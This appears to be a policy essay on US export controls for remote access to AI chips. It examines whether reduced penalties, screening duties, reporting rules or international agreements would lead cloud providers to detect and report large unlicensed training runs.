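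*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) is a more direct test of recognition. Tang and colleagues at MIT invited others to identify the type of neural network in a job from measurements such as how busy its processors were. They used labeled jobs from a university computing center, whose users had no reason to disguise their work. Good results on this data would show that ordinary training is recognizable, but not that a provider could catch someone trying to avoid detection.

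Changes in training methods may make training jobs harder for cloud providers to recognize. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the best ones. Much of that work is the same as running a finished model, so a training job can look partly like a chatbot serving customers.

Developers can also reduce the traffic between machines. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) introduced a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training on a standard collection of text while communicating 500 times less, though the experiments used small models. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar et al., 2024) describes training a language model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents, contributed by 30 independent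 providers.

INTELLECT-1 was trained openly and used only about a thousandth of 10^26 operations, but it shows that splitting a training run among providers is now a practical loophole. To detect such a run, providers would have to compare their records or send them to someone who could.

### What providers do now

Large providers have several chances to question a customer before it gets many chips. A new Amazon Web Services account typically starts with a limit of zero on the most powerful GPU servers, and the customer has to ask for more. The limits help Amazon manage scarce equipment and prevent fraud, but they also mean that few people can anonymously rent a cluster near the BIS threshold. Smaller companies often rent single servers to anyone with an email address and a payment card, but a customer would need 95 H100 servers to exceed the threshold, and even a careless provider should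 notice that many in one account.

Specialist chip-rental companies know who their biggest customers are. CoreWeave, an American firm, reported in its 2025 prospectus that Microsoft had supplied 62 percent of its revenue the year before. Contracts of that size take lawyers months to negotiate. If the customer is a new trading company, the provider can use the negotiations to ask who owns it and why it needs the chips.

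Standard contracts cover less than the new rule requires. Amazon Web Services has long required customers to promise that neither they nor their owners are on a list of sanctioned or restricted parties, and it makes them responsible for using its services legally. A private company in Hangzhou that is on no such list can truthfully make that promise, but its provider abroad would still need a license to rent it 759 H100s.

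Microsoft went further in principle by endorsing a "know your cloud, your customers and your content" approach for the most powerful AI systems in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). This was a proposal for regulation, not a description of its own checks, although Microsoft had by then rebuilt its screening after its sanctions violations.

The November rule has already changed how companies outside the United States act. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. These reports are only weeks old, and some of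 the business may resume once companies get licenses. But the speed of the reaction suggests that operators, lenders and suppliers can identify many of the affected customers when their own access to chips or money depends on it.

Governments may also give operators names to check. Five days after the rule took effect, Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) reported that Malaysia's investment agency had issued such an order. Operators can easily add seven names to a screening system, but the names will not help them recognize an unlisted company with a Chinese parent or a new front company, and the American rule requires them to look for both.

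## Would reduced penalties lead cloud providers to screen customers and report suspected training?

Reduced penalties can encourage reports from cloud providers that have already broken the rules, but they do very little to encourage screening, or reports from providers that have done nothing wrong. A provider decides whether to screen a customer before it knows whether anything is wrong. It decides whether to report the customer later, when it has a suspicion and the customer is often still paying.

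### A thousand chips for three months

Suppose a provider with a data center in Japan rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, without a license, to a new trading company in Singapore whose parent is in Shenzhen. The chips' total processing performance is 15.8 million, above the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million, so the provider needs a license if it knows about the parent.

The contract covers 2.16 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, which makes the contract worth $5.9 million. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it would be worth $7.6 million. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so the same contract for 1,000 B200s would be worth $20.6 million.

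The civil maximum is twice the value of the transaction, or $11.8 million if BIS values the transaction by the rent. BIS might instead use the market value of the chips, since the rule regulates the transfer of chips and not the sale of computing time. At $25,000 per chip, the transaction would be worth $25 million and the maximum would be $50 million.

Screening costs little by comparison. My rough guess is that screening one customer of this size would cost $25,000, enough to pay for a week or two of an analyst's time and a search of company records by a law firm in Singapore. That is 0.4 percent of the rent. Even $100,000 would be less than 2 percent.

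Now suppose that the sales team ignored signs of the Shenzhen parent, and the compliance staff find the emails after the contract ends. Disclosing would cost $500,000 in legal and staff expenses. BIS treats the case as ordinary and imposes the highest base penalty its guidelines allow, which is half the rent if the provider discloses and all of it if not. The provider saves money by disclosing if it thinks the chance of detection is above 58 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

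| Assumption | Cost of disclosing | Cost of silence if BIS finds out | Disclosure pays if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3.5 million | $5.9 million | 58% |
| H100s at the advertised price | $4.3 million | $7.6 million | 57% |
| B200s instead of H100s | $10.8 million | $20.6 million | 52% |
| BIS goes by the value of the chips | $13.0 million | $25.0 million | 52% |
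| Legal and staff expenses of $2 million | $5.0 million | $5.9 million | 84% |
| The provider also loses $2 million of future business either way | $5.5 million | $7.9 million | 69% |
| BIS imposes the statutory maximum for concealment | $3.5 million | $11.8 million | 29% |
| Disclosure leads only to a warning letter | $0.5 million | $5.9 million | 8% |
| Silence, if discovered, brings a one in five chance of losing access to new chips, at a cost of $100 million | $3.5 million | $25.9 million | 13% |

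The rental price has little effect on the threshold, because a higher price raises the penalty whether or not the provider discloses. The threshold depends far more on how leniently BIS treats a provider that discloses compared with one it catches.

For a provider outside the United States, access to chips probably matters most. BIS may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, but it can stop that company from getting more American chips. In the November rule, BIS lists Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions among the measures it may take against foreign companies involved in evasion. The threat of these measures encourages disclosure only if BIS reliably spares companies that disclose. If disclosing carried a 5 percent chance of the same loss, the threshold would rise from 13 percent to 33 percent.

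Nobody outside the government knows the chance of detection, and officials may not know it either. BIS could learn about the rental from a former employee, a bank, a chip supplier, or the Chinese parent itself, since AI companies often describe their hardware in technical papers. If the chance were only 5 percent, getting caught would have to cost the provider about $69 million before disclosure would save it money, and a civil penalty based on the rent would be far smaller than that.

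### Would the provider screen?

The discount for disclosure gives the provider almost no reason to screen. If the provider screens in time, it can avoid a violation by refusing the customer, applying for a license, or renting the customer 758 H100s, just under the threshold, and losing only about $1.4 million of the rent. It then has nothing to disclose. If it never screens, it may never find a violation to disclose.

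A discount for having a compliance program doesn't help much either, because the rule applies only to a provider with knowledge of the customer's headquarters or parent. If a provider screened carefully and the customer deceived it with forged records, the provider probably lacked that knowledge and did not break the rule, so there would be no penalty to reduce.

The same feature of the rule may reward a provider for not investigating its customers. A provider that finds the Shenzhen parent has to give up some business or apply for a license, while a competitor that doesn't check can sign the contract. Records of past checks can also be used against a company. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) makes this point about the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own. If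 an exporter had recorded a listed party's minority stake in a customer when that stake was no obstacle to a sale, the record could later count as knowledge and oblige the exporter to investigate further.

The usual reply is that the law already treats willful blindness as knowledge, and a new company with no history that wants 1,000 chips is a fairly obvious warning sign. BIS went further in the Affiliates Rule. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* describes a new red flag for an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but can't determine the size of the stake. The exporter then needs a license, just as it would if it knew the stake was large enough to trigger the rule. BIS suspended that rule from November 2025 to November 2026. The remote-access rule has no equivalent presumption for customers with unknown parents, although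 BIS requires data centers to investigate their customers' ownership.

How well the reply works depends on what BIS can prove. Suppose one in ten new companies asking for this many chips has a hidden Chinese parent. Screening costs $25,000 per applicant, and each refusal leaves the chips idle for two weeks, which loses the provider about $921,000 in rent. On average, screening costs about $117,000 per applicant. If the provider never screens and BIS catches and fines 30 percent of the unlicensed rentals, the expected penalty is about $178,000 per applicant, so screening is cheaper. If BIS can prove knowledge in only half the cases it discovers, the expected penalty falls to about $89,000, so not screening is cheaper.

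Deliberate ignorance is thus a poor strategy for a large direct contract, where the warning signs are plain and a prosecutor can ask why nobody made a $25,000 inquiry. It works better for a provider that sells through resellers, because the provider might never receive a document that mentions the final customer, and each reseller's order may look ordinary. A penalty for failing to screen would work better there than any discount, because BIS would only have to prove that the provider didn't make the checks.

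Reduced penalties also motivate only providers that would otherwise be penalized, and until recently those that just rented out chips seldom were. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the existing license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS added that, until further notice, bona fide data-center operators did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance. This sensibly avoided sudden shutdowns, but it also gave those operators little reason to disclose anything. The November rule creates a clearer liability, though BIS has yet to show how strictly it will enforce it.

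A provider that screens may lose customers to one that doesn't. American companies made this objection to the 2024 proposal that would have required them to identify foreign customers, because their foreign competitors would have had no such duty. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective and would make American cloud providers less competitive. The CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, raised similar concerns.

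The CCIA represents companies that would have had to pay for the checks, but its objection is reasonable, and reduced penalties do not resolve it. A provider that screens customers loses the contract immediately, while a reduced penalty helps only if the provider later breaks the rules. Requiring all competitors to screen works better because they then bear the same cost. The November rule partly does this by covering data centers in any foreign country if they use advanced American chips.

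The cost of refusing a customer also depends on the rental market. H100 rental prices were still rising in late November, so a provider that turned away the trading company could probably find another customer within weeks. In a slump, the same refusal might cost it most of the $5.9 million, and enforcement would have to be stricter to get providers to screen as much.

Rewards that a provider receives in advance may persuade it more than reduced penalties would. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made rigorous customer screening against unauthorized remote access a condition of licenses for certain chips going to China, so a buyer has to set up the screening before it can get the chips. The same condition could apply to a Japanese or Malaysian provider that needs a license, and the provider would value the license whether or not it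 ever expected to pay a fine.

### Would it report?

A provider that has already broken the rule faces the choice in the table, and a large enough difference between the two penalties could persuade it to report. A provider that has done nothing wrong has less to gain from reporting. Suppose the compliance staff discover the Shenzhen parent before the contract begins and turn the company down. A report to BIS would be useful, because the company will probably try another provider next, but the provider faces no penalty for the report to reduce.

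BIS's credit for tips about others has a small value to a cloud provider. If the provider expects a 5 percent chance of a $5.9 million penalty in the next few years, and expects the tip to reduce that penalty by 20 percent, the credit is worth about $59,000. A 1 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $10 million would outweigh it, with an expected cost of $100,000. Removing the risk of a lawsuit, as the law does for banks, would do more for the provider than doubling the credit.

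The Stored Communications Act may forbid cloud providers from reporting suspected training. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, raised this objection to the 2024 proposal and considered the act's exceptions irrelevant to the proposed reports (USCBC 2024).

Several industry groups warned in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that requiring reports about large AI models would undermine trust in American providers. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* added that the required customer records would be inconsistent with privacy rights and would attract government demands and hackers. These objections are weaker against a rule that covers only contracts for hundreds of advanced chips than against one that covers every foreign customer, because few individuals rent that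 many chips and a provider already has to know a great deal about a customer that does. Large developers would still worry about competitors or foreign governments learning their plans.

### Reporting before the model is finished

The timing of disclosure matters more for AI training than for payments. If a bank discloses a year late that it has been handling a sanctioned company's payments, officials can still stop the next payment and sometimes freeze the company's money. A trained model is a set of files that the customer can copy to another country within hours, and a report made after that can't recover it.

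The 2.16 million chip-hours in the example are more than three quarters of what DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. The provider could send BIS its first notice on the last day of the contract, then take the full 180 days allowed to submit its complete account, long after the customer had taken the model away.

Existing law discourages some of this delay. Once the provider knows about the parent, continuing to serve the company is a deliberate violation, which can make the case egregious and lead to criminal charges. Delay is harder to deter while the provider only suspects. If a billing clerk notices on day 20 that the payments come from Shenzhen, the provider still expects $4.6 million in rent over the remaining 70 days, which gives it a good reason to investigate slowly.

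A discount that shrinks with time would reduce this temptation. For example, a provider might get 90 percent off if it reported within three days of the first warning sign and suspended the customer's access, and 50 percent off if it reported later. With 90 percent off, disclosing the violation in the example would cost at most about $1.1 million, which would be cheaper on average than staying silent if the chance of detection was above 18 percent. The later discount should not fall to zero, because a provider that discovered the parent only after training ended would then stay silent, and officials might never learn that the model existed or who had it.

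Suspending access probably matters more than the report, because it can stop the training on the same day. The suspension should also block downloads, since a customer that realizes it is suspected can copy a partly trained model and continue elsewhere. The main drawback is that the provider might stop a lawful job. The rent in the example is about $66,000 a day, so the provider would have to refund about $200,000 for a mistaken suspension of three days. The delay might cost the customer much more, so the provider would need a contract that allowed suspensions and limited its liability for them.

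### Four ways to design the incentives

**Discounts alone** mainly help a provider that knows it has broken the rule and expects the government to find out. In the example, a 50 percent discount makes disclosure worthwhile only when the chance of detection is above 58 percent, which is when officials gain least from a confession. The discount offers nothing to a provider that has not looked for violations, or to one that discovered the problem before it signed a contract.

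**Discounts with a surcharge for concealment** are closer to BIS policy since 2024. Raising the penalty for not disclosing a known violation to the statutory maximum lowers the threshold to 29 percent without reducing the penalty for disclosed violations. But a provider can avoid the surcharge by never finding the violation, so the surcharge needs to be paired with a duty to screen.

**A full defense** would protect a provider that met a published screening standard, even if a forbidden customer got through. The nearest published model is the exemption in BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) for providers with satisfactory programs to deter abuse, although it would have excused them only from identity checks, not from penalties. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worked with the Cyber Threat Alliance on ways to establish such programs.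 *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* lists a consortium of providers as one option, which could make the exemption more practical for small firms.

The main difficulty is defining the standard. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that BIS had given too little guidance on what a "risk-based" identification program needed to comply, and wanted the department to promote industry-vetted deterrence programs before it imposed the rule. CCIA also criticized the exemption process. A vague standard would leave providers about as uncertain as they are now, but front companies could use a precise one to learn exactly what to fake. The defense would also give providers a reason to stop asking questions once they had finished the official checks.

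Officials could reduce that last problem by withdrawing the defense from any provider that saw a warning sign and did not report it promptly. Even an innocent provider would then have a reason to report, because its protection would depend on it. The defense would be most valuable if providers were liable even for violations they did not know about. With a 30 percent chance of detection, a provider that unknowingly served the trading company would face an expected penalty of about $1.8 million, which the defense would remove.

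A legal duty to screen customers and report suspected training would apply whether or not a provider expects to break the law. The 2024 proposal, with its identity checks and training reports, is again the closest model. DataBreachToday reported that the Commerce Department expected it to affect as many as 1,837 providers and resellers and acknowledged that at least some would face compliance costs.

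USCBC objected that sophisticated customers could easily get around the identity checks. This is a fair criticism of any screening rule, including the November one, and it applies equally to a full defense. But a front company that has to invent an owner, a business and a source of funds leaves evidence that investigators can use later, and some front companies will make mistakes.

A duty to report would also have to fit with the existing rewards for voluntary disclosure. Under the Justice Department's policy, a report doesn't count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to disclose the misconduct. If a provider's required report about a customer revealed the provider's own crime, the provider might therefore lose its chance of a declination. Unless prosecutors exempted such reports from this rule, providers would have a reason to write them as vaguely as possible.

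The record of banks and platforms favors requiring providers to report on customers, since no voluntary discount has produced reports on a similar scale. The requirement should probably cover only large contracts and carry moderate penalties, so that providers do not flood investigators with weak reports as banks have done. A full defense for providers that comply properly would give them some certainty, and discounts would still be useful for violations that a provider discovers later.

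### One provider and several governments

An international agreement would add enforcers. The provider in the example might answer to Japan because its data center is there, to the United States because of its chips, and to a third country where it has its headquarters. If each government had its own penalties, a promise of leniency from one would not bind the others.

Suppose that Japan and the third country could each fine the provider $3 million, and that all three governments shared what they learned. If only the United States offered a 50 percent discount, disclosing would cost the provider about $9.5 million and being detected about $11.9 million. Disclosure would then save money only if the chance of detection was above 79 percent. If all three governments offered the same discount, the threshold would fall to 54 percent. A provider can save more from a small discount offered by every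 government than from a large one offered by a single government.

European antitrust law has had this problem. The shipping company DHL reported a freight cartel to the European Commission and received conditional immunity, but Italy's competition authority treated a competitor, Schenker, as the first to report the Italian road-freight part and fined DHL. In 2016 the EU's highest court held that the Commission's handling of an immunity application did not bind the national authority. EU law now lets companies that apply to the Commission file short applications with national authorities to keep their place in line. Under an agreement on AI training, a single notice could similarly fix the date of disclosure in every member country.

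| Design | What the governments would have to agree on |
|---|---|
| Discounts alone | A common date for the disclosure, and a minimum discount that all of them would honor |
| Discounts with a surcharge | What counts as knowing about a violation, and a limit on the combined surcharge |
| Full defense | One screening standard, and independent checks on the governments that certify providers |
| Plain duty | National laws with similar duties, a common place to send reports, and legal protection for providers in every member country |

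Mutual recognition creates a particular risk for the full defense. If every country accepted every other country's certificates, providers could seek approval from whichever government checked least. Members would need to inspect one another's certification systems and be able to reject certificates from a government that failed inspection.

Conflicts between national laws are a bigger obstacle to a duty to screen. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warned that the EU's data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership information that BIS's Affiliates Rule required. Members of an agreement could change their own privacy laws to permit the checks, but if a country such as China stayed out, a provider with a large business there might have to violate either that country's law or the duty to screen.

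A treaty limit on the size of training runs would make penalties even less useful as an incentive, because the provider might have broken no rule. But it would make reporting simpler. Governments could require providers to report every customer that used more than a fixed number of chip-hours in three months, even if the provider suspected nothing. Each customer's chip-hours are on the provider's invoices, so the provider could not claim ignorance.

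At 40 percent of full speed, the 1,000 H100s in the example would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. A developer trying to exceed a limit of 10^26 would need more than thirty such contracts, and could sign each with a different provider. None of those providers would see anything illegal, but an international inspectorate that received all their reports could total the operations if it could tell when several customers were working for the same developer.

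Developers could still rent chips in countries outside the agreement. The United States can already put some pressure on such countries. Stan notes that the November rule allows import restrictions and new license requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Members of an agreement could jointly refuse to supply chips to countries without a similar reporting duty, although chips already there would remain available for rent.
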